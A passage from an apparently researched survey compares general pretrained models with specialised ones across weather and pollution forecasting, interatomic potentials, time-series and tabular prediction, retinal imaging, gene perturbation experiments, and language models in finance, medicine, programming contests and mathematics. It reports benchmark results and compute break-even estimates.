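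| Forecast | Operational system | Share of targets on which Aurora was level or better | Main fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution, 5 days | CAMS | 74% | 2017–2022, plus older, coarser data |
| Ocean waves, 10 days | ECMWF's wave model | 86% | 2016–2021 |
| Cyclone tracks, 5 days | Official forecasts from seven centres | 100% | Ordinary weather data only |
| Weather on a grid of about 10 km, 10 days | ECMWF's high-resolution simulator | 92% | 2016–2022 |

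A target is usually one variable at one height and one lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). For cyclones, a simple program followed the point of lowest pressure through Aurora's forecast. Its tracks were on average 18–24% more accurate than the official ones, depending on the region.

The percentages count wins regardless of their size. The simulators were often better at the shortest lead times, and CAMS was better on ozone in the upper atmosphere. Bodnar and colleagues also scored the pollution forecasts against CAMS's own estimate of the atmosphere, so any error in that estimate did not count against Aurora. They checked wind and temperature forecasts more independently, against measurements from over 13,000 weather stations, and Aurora again beat ECMWF's simulator at every lead time up to ten days.

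Aurora produces a five-day pollution forecast in about two minutes on one graphics processor, which Bodnar and colleagues estimate is 50,000 times as fast as CAMS. Each adaptation of Aurora took a small team four to eight weeks, whereas a physical model typically takes years to develop.

### How much of the gain comes from generality?

All four operational systems rely on physical simulation, so Aurora's wins over them mainly show that a learned model can beat simulation. To isolate the benefit of broad training, Bodnar and colleagues ran two further experiments comparing the pretrained network with the same network trained from scratch on the data for one task. Pretraining improved the pollution forecasts by 54% on average and the fine-grained weather forecasts by 25%. These gains are much larger than the few per cent that physics pretraining gave PhysiX.

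*AIFS-COMPO* (Harder, Flemming and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic specialist than a network with 1.3 billion parameters, which one would not choose for a short data record. ECMWF trained the AIFS-COMPO model only to forecast air composition and the weather that affects it, using data from 2003 to 2023. When tested against independent observations, it was comparable to or better than the CAMS simulator for several key pollutants. Bodnar and colleagues tested Aurora differently, so we can't tell from these results whether Aurora or AIFS-COMPO is more accurate.

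Training AIFS-COMPO took about five days on 16 graphics processors, or 1,920 GPU-hours. Aurora's pretraining took seven times as many GPU-hours. If the processors were equally fast and adapting Aurora to each task required no compute, a forecasting centre would save compute with a model like Aurora only if it had more than seven tasks like AIFS-COMPO's.

The specialist, AIFS-COMPO, also soon saves more computing than its training used. It takes 50 seconds on one GPU to make a five-day forecast, while the simulator needs about 1,000 seconds on 8,000 CPUs. Even if one GPU-hour counts as 100 CPU-hours, the savings match the computing used for training after about 86 forecasts, or six weeks at two forecasts a day. This leaves out the computing used to produce the training data, which CAMS already had. ECMWF also still has to run the CAMS system that combines satellite observations with a simulation,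 because AIFS-COMPO starts its forecasts from the result.

Cyclone forecasting provides the clearest case for training on several kinds of data together. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) present WeatherNext Cyclones, which Google DeepMind trained jointly on about 20 terabytes of global weather data and 10 megabytes of cyclone records. The records cover nearly 5,000 storms, far too few to teach a model how the atmosphere works, but they include peak wind speeds that the coarse weather data miss. This combination resembles Baxter's division of a learner into a large shared part and a small part for each task.

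Specialised simulators had long predicted a cyclone's strength better than global models. WeatherNext Cyclones' three-day strength forecasts were on average 3.75 knots more accurate than those of the US HAFS model, one of the best specialised simulators. At five days, its average track error was 230 km, against 370 km for ECMWF's set of simulations. To isolate the effect of joint training, the team also trained a version without the cyclone records. At long lead times, adding the records improved track forecasts by about as much as starting the forecast six hours later would.

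The simulators are still useful. Hurricane forecasters routinely average several models, and at long lead times the existing average predicted intensity better than WeatherNext Cyclones did alone. Combining the two gave an intensity error about 6% lower than that of the existing average.

### What forecasting centres run

On ordinary forecasts up to about ten days ahead, Aurora has strong competition from models built only for that purpose. It originally beat one of them, GraphCast, on over 91% of targets. But GraphCast has only 36.7 million parameters, according to *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026), so Aurora's size may explain part of its lead. *Learning to Advect* (2026) compares Aurora with PARADIS, a newer weather model, on forecasts for 2022. Aurora was level or slightly behind at one day and ahead at ten, for example by 0.59 to 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

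Aurora and its rivals now also produce ensembles, sets of forecasts that show the range of possible outcomes. Microsoft's *Aurora 1.5* adds ensembles and 22 weather variables, and beats ECMWF's simulated ensemble on 88.9% of the targets tested. WeatherNext Cyclones beats the same ensemble on 99.2% of its own targets. The two tests cover different variables and years, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

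ECMWF runs its own model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based system. When ECMWF (2025) made the ensemble version of AIFS operational, it reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models on measures such as surface temperature. With an upgrade in May 2026, ECMWF stopped its experimental runs of Aurora, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet. Three of those four are weather-only models, so the decision is weak evidence for or against general models.

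A centre with its own model can retrain it whenever the data change. When ECMWF upgraded its simulator, the previous version of AIFS did worse starting from the new output, so the centre fine-tuned a new version on that output. Fine-tuning took 7,900 training steps, compared with 300,000 for pretraining. The new version also forecasts waves and cyclone tracks, so AIFS, which began as a weather specialist, is becoming more general.

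For other tasks, ECMWF trains separate models that share a design and software. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) forecasts up to six weeks ahead. It uses a coarser grid and time steps of one day instead of six hours, and the longer steps limit the build-up of errors. Much of ECMWF's saving therefore comes from reusing code and expertise across tasks, which doesn't require a single set of weights. AIFS-SUBS and AIFS-COMPO are both experimental, and ECMWF (2026) still treats the CAMS simulator as the benchmark for accuracy and reliability in air quality.

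At the US National Hurricane Center, forecasters have begun using WeatherNext Cyclones as one of several sources for their official forecasts.

### What an interatomic potential computes

To simulate a material, a computer calculates the force on every atom, moves each atom a tiny distance and repeats. Each step typically covers about a femtosecond, a millionth of a nanosecond, so simulating a nanosecond takes about a million force calculations, or queries.

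The standard accurate method for simulating atoms is density functional theory (DFT), which approximately calculates the arrangement of electrons. It is too slow for large systems or long simulations. An interatomic potential leaves out the electrons and calculates the atoms' energy and the forces on them from their positions. Older potentials used fixed formulas, which are often unreliable when bonds break or a material has defects. Machine-learned potentials are surrogates for DFT, and *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026) calls them by far the most mature use of machine learning for atoms.

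Researchers at first had to fit a separate machine-learned potential to each material. A potential learns how an atom's energy depends on its neighbours, and data on carbon atoms beside other carbon atoms are little help with lithium beside silicon, so each new material required new DFT calculations. Universal potentials avoid this because they are trained on structures that cover much of the periodic table.

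MACE-MP-0 is an early example that many researchers still use as a starting point, and Meta's UMA models are a more recent one. According to *UniFFBench* (2025), the UMA training data contain half a billion structures, including molecules, solid materials and catalysts. The largest UMA model has 1.4 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million at a time, so its size adds relatively little to the computation each query needs.

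UMA covers molecules as well as solids, and this doesn't seem to have made it worse at solids. *UMA* (2025) compares it with eSEN-30M-OAM, a universal potential for inorganic materials. In a test of predicting which crystals are stable, eSEN scored 0.925 out of 1, and three versions of UMA scored between 0.913 and 0.929. In predicting the highest vibration frequency of crystals, the newest small UMA had an error of 10.6 kelvin, compared with 15.0 for eSEN. But both models are broad, so these results don't show how either compares with a potential fitted to one material.

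### Does a universal potential save reference calculations?

In *Data-Efficient Construction of Material-Specific Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) fine-tuned five universal potentials, including MACE-MP-0, on seven materials, such as a battery material, an alkaline solution and an organic crystal. Each training set had 10, 200 or 2,000 atomic configurations with DFT energies and forces. For comparison, they also trained three of the designs from scratch on the same data.

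Ten configurations were too few for reliable fine-tuning, and 200 were enough only for some materials. With 2,000, fine-tuning was reliable, but so was training from scratch with two of the three designs. MACE and SevenNet were often slightly more accurate without pretraining, while GRACE was considerably less accurate without it. Hänseroth and Dreßler caution that the smallest differences are close to the uncertainty in DFT itself.

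They also checked whether the potentials could predict a rare event in molybdenum disulphide, in which a sulphur atom jumps into a neighbouring gap and its energy rises and falls along the way.

| MACE potential | Force error (eV/Å) | Correct energy curve for the jump? |
|---|---|---|
| Universal, without fine-tuning | 0.510 | No |
| Fine-tuned on 200 configurations | 0.039 | No |
| Fine-tuned on 2,000 | 0.030 | Yes |
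| Trained from scratch on 2,000 | 0.013 | Yes, but less smooth |

With 200 configurations, the force error was already less than a tenth of the universal model's, but the predicted jump was still wrong. Average error mostly reflects common arrangements of atoms, while the speed of a chemical process may depend on a rare one.

Other studies found a clearer advantage for pretraining. In *Pre-training, fine-tuning, and distillation (PFD)* (2025), a universal potential fine-tuned on 100 configurations of a solid battery electrolyte was more accurate than one trained from scratch on 1,000. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reviews a comparison in which the energy error was 3.9 meV per atom after fine-tuning and 10.6 after training from scratch on carefully selected data. These studies used other materials, and the electrolyte study used another base model, DPA-2. Fine-tuning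 seems most useful when a researcher can run only a few hundred DFT calculations, but how much data it saves depends heavily on the material and the network's design.

Even a potential trained from scratch can save more computation in a single simulation than its training requires. Hänseroth and Dreßler got similar accuracy whether they took every tenth or every hundredth frame of a DFT simulation, so their 2,000 configurations required only about 20,000 frames. If each frame is one femtosecond, that is 2% of the DFT steps in a nanosecond. A universal potential can save part of that 2%, which matters most to researchers who study many materials.

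### Where universal potentials fail

In most of the training data, atoms are near their equilibrium positions. Universal potentials therefore tend to underestimate the energy of strained or unusual arrangements, a bias researchers call softening. It can make simulated atoms move or react too easily. High pressure may cause similar problems because it pushes atoms closer together than they are in most of the training data.

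Surfaces are another weak point, because atoms there lack some of the neighbours they would have inside a solid. *Fine-Tuning Bulk-oriented Universal Interatomic Potentials for Surfaces* (2025) adapted MACE potentials trained mainly on the interiors of solids. For gold, fine-tuning needed 20 passes through the data, while training from scratch needed 200. For two oxides, ruthenium dioxide and bismuth vanadate, both methods needed the same number of passes.

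Some simulations also fail to finish. UniFFBench tested universal potentials against experimental measurements and found that their time per step differed up to fourfold. Accounting for how often each model completed its simulations raised the practical difference to more than 53-fold. For a long simulation, a slower model that finishes reliably can take less computing time overall.

### Why general models paid off in these fields

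One reason is that their training tasks have so much in common. Aurora's data all describe the same planet, and although UMA's molecules and crystals look very different, the same laws govern their electrons. Aurora improved as Bodnar and colleagues added more varied datasets, whereas some of the cross-domain fluid models got worse when they were trained on unrelated equations.

Another reason is that others had already produced most of the data. Bodnar and colleagues acknowledge that they could adapt Aurora within weeks only because decades of work on traditional forecasting had produced so much data. Universal potentials similarly draw on large shared collections of DFT results, such as the Materials Project. Aurora's 13,400 GPU-hours therefore understate the computation needed to build a general model in a field without such archives. This may limit how far the success of these models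 carries over to fields such as car design, where engineers often have to run the training simulations themselves.

Both fields also have many users with small or unusual needs. *Enabling joint chemical and meteorological data assimilation with an atmospheric foundation model* (2026) describes AuroraChem, a version of Aurora for atmospheric chemistry on a very coarse grid. Fine-tuning it took about two hours on one graphics processor. Microsoft reports that the start-up Terradot is using Aurora to help estimate how much carbon dioxide crushed rock removes from the air. Users like these are unlikely to train their own global weather model.

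### Long simulations and distillation

Specialised models have a stronger case when one user needs to run the model a huge number of times. ECMWF's AI ensemble makes 51 forecasts four times a day, each with 60 six-hour steps, or about 12,000 steps a day. Simulating a single nanosecond of atomic motion takes as many steps as that ensemble takes in 12 weeks. A chemist may want hundreds of nanoseconds, so the compute per step matters far more to a chemist than to a forecaster.

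The universal potentials in UniFFBench took between 0.7 and 2.8 seconds per step, so a million steps, which have to run one after another, would take between 8 and 32 days. *Graph atomic cluster expansion for foundational machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) notes that universal potentials are often slower than those made for particular chemistries, and harder to spread over many processors.

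Distillation can produce a faster model from a universal potential. A researcher uses the universal potential, called the teacher, to calculate energies and forces for many structures, then trains a smaller and simpler student on the results. This needs no new DFT calculations. *Distillation of atomistic foundation models across architectures and chemical domains* (Gardner, 2025) reports students more than 10 times as fast as their teachers, or more than 100 times as fast when the student is a simpler type of model.

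The threshold V*, above which a specialist uses less compute in total than a general model, can then be very low. Suppose the teacher takes 0.7 seconds per step on one GPU, the student is ten times as fast, and distillation takes 100 GPU-hours. The student would save that much GPU time after about 570,000 steps, or just over half a nanosecond of simulated time.

A student model usually reproduces its teacher's errors, including softening, so correcting the teacher first is often worthwhile. The GRACE developers fine-tuned their universal potential on alloys of many metals, then distilled it into a simpler model that runs on ordinary processors. The student's energy errors were similar to those of potentials that other researchers had built for the same alloys. *A Lightweight Universal Machine-Learning Interatomic Potential via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) trains a small student that remains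 universal, which would suit users who need speed across many materials.

Distillation lets the owner of a general model benefit even when users switch to specialists. In the earlier example with 300 tasks, the most frequent tasks moved to specialists and stopped contributing to the general model's cost. Here the specialists are distilled from the general model, so the heaviest users still have a reason to help pay for it, even if they never use it to run their simulations.

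## Do general models win on time series, tables, medical images and cells?

Weather models and interatomic potentials can rely on physical laws that hold for every query. Many other kinds of data share no such laws. No equation connects a shop's weekly sales with the flow of a river, or one bank's loan records with another's. A general model for such data has to rely on looser regularities, such as the daily or yearly cycles in many time series.

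General models' results range from a clear lead on most tables to repeated failures to beat simple formulas on gene experiments.

### How much training data do classical forecasters need?

A classical forecasting method fits a fairly simple model to the one series being forecast. A pretrained forecaster predicts the next values of any series from its recent ones, without training on that series. In *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, Jerome and Simon (2026) measured how much training data classical methods need to match pretrained forecasters, so their break-even point is a number of training samples, not queries.

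They used 30 public datasets, such as hospital visits and electricity demand, and forecast one series from each. They ran six pretrained models from three families (Chronos-Bolt, Moirai and Lag-Llama), mainly zero-shot, against four classical methods:

- seasonal naive, which repeats the last seasonal cycle
- ETS, or exponential smoothing, which gives recent values more weight
- ARIMA, which predicts each value from earlier values and earlier errors
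- XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

They trained the classical methods on the most recent 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100% of the training data. The break-even point was the smallest training set with which any classical method matched the best zero-shot model. The table shows errors relative to those of the seasonal naive rule on the training data, and lower is better.

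| Outcome | Datasets | Training samples at break-even | Example, with all the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained models ahead at every size | 16 | None | Pedestrian counts: 0.38 for the best pretrained model, 1.29 for the best classical method |
| Classical methods overtake with at most 5% of the data | 6 | 21 to 6,324 | Exchange rates: 1.74 and 1.62 |
| Classical methods overtake with 20–100% | 8 | 24 to 22,177 | Monthly series from the M3 forecasting competition: 2.06 and 0.60 |

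On two of the last eight datasets, a pretrained model moved ahead again once the classical methods had all the data. Pretrained models therefore won on 18 of 30 datasets with full training data. Six of the ten methods were pretrained, so 18 wins is also the number expected by chance. The two Chronos-Bolt models provide stronger evidence, because one or the other had the lowest error of all ten methods on 13 datasets, compared with six expected by chance.

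The six datasets with an early break-even are mostly smooth series, such as exchange rates and wind power, in which each value is close to the one before. Simple extrapolation is hard to beat on such data.

Fine-tuning rarely helped, unlike in physics, where most pretrained models needed it. Jerome and Simon mainly used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. With all the training data, LoRA improved the best forecast by more than 5% on three datasets and worsened it by more than 5% on 11. On one weekly series with 227 training samples, the error rose by 52%, probably because the model overfitted. Updating all the weights beat zero-shot use on only nine datasets.

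Jerome and Simon also tried to predict the outcome from each series' length, seasonality, noise and autocorrelation (how closely its values resemble earlier ones). A classifier using these four features chose the correct row of the table for 40.0% of datasets, whereas always guessing the first row would have been right for 53.3%. The study had only thirty datasets, which is few for training a classifier, so a larger study might find a useful pattern.

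Jerome and Simon recommend only one rule, which is to start with a pretrained model, without fine-tuning, if a series has fewer than 700 training samples and some seasonality. Ten datasets fit this description. With less than 20% of the training data, the classical methods lost on four of them and could not run on the other six because there were too few samples. With all the training data, the classical methods won on four of the ten. For other series, Jerome and Simon advise a small trial of both kinds of method.

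### What the forecasting test leaves out

The pretrained models always received the full history as input, up to their limits of 2,048 values for Chronos-Bolt and 512 for Moirai. Only the amount of data used to train the classical methods changed. The study therefore applies to a company that has a long history and is deciding how much of it to use for training. It doesn't show what happens when a shop has been open for only three weeks, because the pretrained model would also have little input.

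Shorter histories hurt some pretrained forecasters. When Sikder and Pillutla (2026) cut the input to 512 values in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, the error rose by 15.3% for both TimesFM-2.5 and Toto and by 6.2% for Moirai-2.0, but did not clearly change for Chronos-Bolt.

Other choices favoured the pretrained models. Jerome and Simon fitted ARIMA and ETS to at most the latest 200 training samples to keep the computation manageable. On a series with over 10,000 training samples, even the 2% training set exceeds that limit, so extra data could help only XGBoost. Eight of the 16 datasets on which pretrained models always led are that long. ARIMA and ETS also could not use seasonal cycles longer than 24 steps, although a day of 15-minute readings has 96. Better-configured classical methods might have overtaken the pretrained models on some of these datasets.

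### Newer forecasters

The pretrained models in that study date from early 2026 or before. Google released TimesFM-3, which has 330 million parameters, on 31 August 2026. In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026) tested it on 7,200 series they had simulated, which it could not have seen in training. This matters because, according to an estimate they cite, only about 6% of 401 datasets used to evaluate such models had never appeared in any of the models' training data.

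The simulations covered nine kinds of process and four lengths, from 24 to 200 values. TimesFM-3 had the lowest average error in 16 of the 36 combinations, and a classical method did in the other 20. But TimesFM-3 was more consistent, with an error never more than 1.31 times that of the best method. The most consistent classical method, ARIMA with automatic settings, reached 2.22 times. ARIMA did worst when it had only two seasonal cycles to learn from. With at least four cycles of data from a seasonal ARIMA process, its error was 21–24% lower than TimesFM-3's.

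On 101 real economic series recorded after the period covered by the models' documented training data, there was no statistically significant difference between TimesFM-3 and the classical methods. A retailer forecasting thousands of varied products without time to check each one may therefore gain more from TimesFM-3 than an economist studying one familiar series.

Pretrained models do better on public leaderboards. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, a 2026 review, reports that three zero-shot models each had a lower overall error on the GIFT-Eval leaderboard than every statistical method in its comparison. However, Sikder and Pillutla calculate that GIFT-Eval's 28 datasets are too few to separate most neighbouring entries in its top ten, so the order near the top means little. All ten are systems that select from or combine several forecasters for each series,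 so none relies on one general model.

### How TabPFN learns from artificial tables

Many business and medical records are stored as tables in which each row describes a customer or patient. The task is to predict one column from the others. The usual method is gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. CatBoost and LightGBM are popular versions. Users train a new model for every table and often try many settings.

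TabPFN, made by the company Prior Labs, is a single pretrained network for all such tables. Its core training uses artificial data:

1. A program draws a random rule that relates some columns to others and uses it to generate a table.
2. It hides the answers in some of the rows.
3. The network predicts the hidden answers from the remaining rows, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the error.
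4. The process repeats with a great many other tables.

The user then gives the network a real table with known answers, plus new rows without answers. The network predicts the missing answers in one forward pass without changing its weights. This is amortized inference with a whole table in place of a single observation. The network has learned a general procedure for using examples, so it needs no earlier data about the user's subject.

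Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes the latest TabPFN model, which has 220 million parameters and accepts up to a million rows and 6,000 columns. By default, it averages eight predictions made from rearranged copies of the table. The results below come from TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. On its Elo scale, a 400-point lead means winning about 10 of 11 comparisons.

| Method | Elo score | Seconds to fit, per 1,000 training rows | Seconds to predict 1,000 new rows |
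|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,866 | 1.83 | 0.44 |
| TabPFN-3.5-Fast | 1,780 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| LightGBM, several tuned models combined | 1,404 | 417 | 2.64 |
| CatBoost, several tuned models combined | 1,394 | 1,346 | 0.34 |
| CatBoost, tuned | 1,382 | 1,346 | 0.04 |
| CatBoost, default settings | 1,355 | 5.88 | 0.02 |

TabPFN is much quicker to set up than tuned CatBoost but takes about 11 times as long per prediction. These times give a rough value for V*, the number of predictions above which the specialised model takes less total time. Against tuned CatBoost, V* is about 3,400 predictions per training row, or 34 million for a table of 10,000 rows. Against default CatBoost, which is only slightly less accurate than the tuned version, V* is about 100,000 for a table of the same size. A company that scores millions of transactions could therefore save computing time with default CatBoost,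 but the predictions would probably be less accurate than TabPFN's. The calculation leaves out TabPFN's pretraining and assumes that time grows in proportion to the number of rows.

That assumption fails for very large tables. Above 128,000 training rows, TabPFN's computing time grows with the square of the number of rows. Tuned conventional neural networks still beat TabPFN-3.5 on tables with over 100,000 rows in BeyondArena, a harder benchmark. They also lead when the test rows come from a later period or a new group, such as another hospital, but TabPFN matches them on such tables with up to 100,000 rows.

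These are the developer's own figures, but a separate comparison had similar results. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the previous version, TabPFN-3, beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting loan defaults and on six of seven for predicting how much a lender loses after a default.

### Retinal images

In their eye-disease study, Isztl and colleagues fine-tuned every model on each of four tasks. The specialised model, RETFound, was much larger than the compact general models pretrained on everyday photographs. The last column gives the average advantage of pretrained models over models trained from scratch.

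| Task | Images | Accuracy of the best compact model | Accuracy of RETFound | Gain from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify conditions in cross-sectional scans | 24,000 | 97.96% | 97.29% | 5.2 points |
| Grade macular oedema (swelling of the central retina) | 2,264 | 99.24% | 99.06% | 10.7 points |
| Detect glaucoma | 114,381 | 93.19% | 92.57% | 9.1 points |
| Grade diabetic retinopathy | 143,669 | 69.61% | 71.15% | 18.4 points |

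The first three rows are closer to a tie than to a win for the general models. Isztl and colleagues used one random seed and reported each model's best validation accuracy. For macular oedema, the gap would be only about four images even if the whole dataset had been used for validation. For glaucoma, RETFound did better on the other two main measures. A tie still favours the compact models, because they have less than a tenth as many parameters.

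The study can't separate the effect of retinal pretraining from the effect of model size, because it included no compact model pretrained on retinal images. In other fields of medicine, specialised pretraining may matter more. *Borrowed Models & Synthetic Pre-Training* (Wu, Mikuni and colleagues, 2026) cites a fetal ultrasound study in which pretraining on about two million ultrasound images worked better than pretraining on over 140 million natural images.

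### Predicting what happens when a gene changes

Biologists can switch a gene off or raise its activity, then measure how thousands of other genes respond. They cannot test every combination, so a model that could predict the untested ones would be useful. Several teams have pretrained general models on measurements from millions of cells, hoping the models would learn how genes affect one another.

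Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five of these models and two other deep networks. Their first task was to predict the effect of raising the activity of two genes at once. The training data covered 100 single genes and 62 pairs, and the test covered another 62 pairs. One baseline simply added the two separate effects:

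activity with A and B raised = activity with A raised + activity with B raised − normal activity

The formula adds the two genes' separate effects on activity, measured on a logarithmic scale, and uses no data on pairs. All seven deep models had substantially larger errors than this sum. The sum can't predict interactions, in which two genes together have an effect that differs from the total of their separate effects, but the deep models were no better at finding them than a baseline that always predicted normal activity.

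The second task was to predict the effect of altering a gene that no training experiment had altered. None of the deep models tested consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a prediction that was just the average result of the training experiments. The best method was a linear model that used data from gene-altering experiments on a different type of cell. Pretraining on large collections of cells helped only a little. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines, so the result may not hold for every kind of cell.

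*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also reported that a simple method beat leading deep models. *Systema* compared three established models with simple averages on ten datasets and found that the averages performed about as well as the models.

Some newer models beat simple baselines. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) presents PerturbedVAE, a model designed for perturbation experiments, which did better than three standard methods, including random forests. *STRAND* (2026) describes a model that could tell the effects of different genes apart better than chance, while a linear baseline could not. Both models use a pretrained model of DNA, so pretraining alone can't explain STRAND's lead.

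Both newer models were built specifically to predict the effects of altering genes, so their successes don't reverse the finding about general cell models. The PerturbedVAE study also found that general cell models retain little information about those effects. In November 2026, *The Delta Gap* still reported that a simple linear baseline beat every deep model it tested on data from one of the same sources. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, describes the question as unresolved, since general models do better on some measures of accuracy.

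### Why the results differ

| Field | Data for the new task | Similarity to the pretraining data | Simple baseline | Result for general models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time series | 26 to 316,224 training samples | Probably high for regular daily or weekly patterns | Strong on smooth series | Ahead on 18 of 30 datasets with full training data |
| Tables | Mostly 500 to 100,000 rows | High by design | Strong: tuned gradient boosting | Well ahead, except on some large tables |
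| Retinal images | 2,264 to 143,669 images | Moderate: everyday photographs | Weak: the same networks without pretraining | About level with a large specialised model |
| Gene pairs | 100 single genes and 62 pairs | Low: few cells with altered genes | Strong: adding separate effects | Behind |

Pretrained models often have an advantage when local data is scarce. Wu and colleagues adapted several models to problems in astronomy, some pretrained on particle physics and others on simple artificial shapes. With about 100 examples or fewer, many of these beat models trained from scratch, but the advantage faded as the number of examples grew. Scarce data doesn't guarantee an advantage, though. The general models lost in the gene experiments even though there was little training data. Among the retinal tasks, pretraining helped most on the one with the most images, which was also the hardest.

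How closely the pretraining data resembles the task also explains some of the pattern. Cell models learned little about the effects of altering genes from unaltered cells, but data from experiments that altered genes in another type of cell helped. Prior Labs can change its artificial data to cover cases where TabPFN does badly, and for the latest version it added more realistic tables with many columns or distinct groups. *Benchmarking Generalist and Specialist Time-Series Foundation Models for PPG-Based Health Assessment* (Kataria, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared general time-series models with models pretrained on pulse signals from wearable and hospital sensors. The specialised models did best overall across 23 tasks, but fine-tuning the whole network narrowed the gap in further tests.

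The apparent value of pretraining also depends on the baseline. *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models* (Maye-Lasserre, Nguyen and Simidjievski, 2026) compared 23 pretrained models of brain recordings with copies that had random weights. Pretraining raised the average score by 0.070, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When both versions also received standard measurements, such as the strength of the signal at each frequency, the gain fell to 0.002. A hospital that already calculates those measurements would gain almost nothing from the pretrained weights on most of the tasks tested.

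## Have general language models displaced specialised ones?

In the fields above, general models tended to do best when their pretraining data resembled the new task. Language models have an advantage here because their training text already covers finance, medicine, mathematics and programming. On difficult tasks in these fields, they now outperform many specialised systems.

Developers can build a specialised language model by training one from scratch for a single field, or by adapting a general model through fine-tuning, distillation or added software designed for the task. General models have largely displaced specialised models trained from scratch. Adapted models often lose their lead when a better general model comes out, but they can be much cheaper to run, and companies still build them.

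### Finance and medicine

In March 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters, trained from scratch on text that was roughly half financial. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared BloombergGPT with GPT-4, a general model OpenAI released the same month. On questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 was right 76% of the time and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people and organisations, but a much simpler model trained on labelled examples of that one task beat both.

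The comparison shows that a company with an exceptional archive could pay for its own model and still do worse on many tasks than with one already on the market. The financial text may still have been useful, because training GPT-4 probably took far more computation, though OpenAI has not published the model's size.

Doctors can use dedicated assistants such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which answer clinical questions from medical literature. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2025) compared these two with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using exam questions and simulated health conversations. The general models did better, and GPT-5 did best. The test favoured the general models somewhat, because exam questions don't measure how well an assistant finds and cites recent evidence, which doctors also value.

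### Programming contests

OpenAI ran a more informative comparison, because it had a general model and a specialised version of the same model. It describes both in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The general model, o1, writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI gave it further training on programming problems to make o1-ioi, which entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. Engineers also designed a procedure for choosing which programs to submit:

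1. Divide each problem into the subtasks that the judges score separately, and generate 10,000 programs for each.
2. Have the model write test inputs, and group the programs that give the same outputs on all of them.
3. Rank the groups by a learned measure of quality and by how their programs do on the tests.
4. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, taking the best groups first and starting with the hardest subtasks.

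With this procedure, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600. Submitting 50 programs at random would have scored 156 on average. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, its next general model, without the procedure. o3 generated about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. It scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

OpenAI also estimated ratings on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests.

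| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 |
| o1-ioi, with further training on programming | 1,807 |
| The same, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 |
| The same, with the full selection procedure | 2,214 |
| o3, without a contest-specific procedure | 2,724 |

Specialisation therefore added 541 points to o1's score, and o3, the next general model, scored another 510 points higher without specialisation. During training, o3 had learned part of the engineers' method. When an answer was hard to check, it often wrote a slow but simple program and compared the results with those of its faster one.

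OpenAI trained o3 with more reinforcement learning than o1, and didn't build a contest version of o3. A specialised system had lost its lead within one generation of models, but *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that specialisation still helps. The Nvidia team added a similar procedure of generating, grouping and ranking programs to gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. The combination reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 olympiad, a first for an open-weight model.

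### Mathematics

In 2024, Google DeepMind's specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with 28 points out of 42. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, general reasoning models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems in ordinary English and kept to the contest's time limits.

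Specialised provers had improved too. Seed-Prover, which the Chinese company ByteDance built to write proofs that a computer can check, eventually proved five of the same six problems. In 2025, general models had caught up with the best provers in the difficulty of the problems they could solve. They were also more convenient to use, but the provers' answers were easier to verify.

General models have since moved beyond olympiad problems. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, and has helped solve long-standing open problems. FrontierMath requires final answers, not formal proofs, so the score can't be compared directly with results from specialised provers.

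### Robot control

Until recently, general models seemed unlikely to displace specialised ones in robotics. Robotics companies train networks called policies, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether general language models could do this work. When the models moved a simulated arm themselves, the best completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. They did far better when supervising a trained policy, but the policy did better still on its own.

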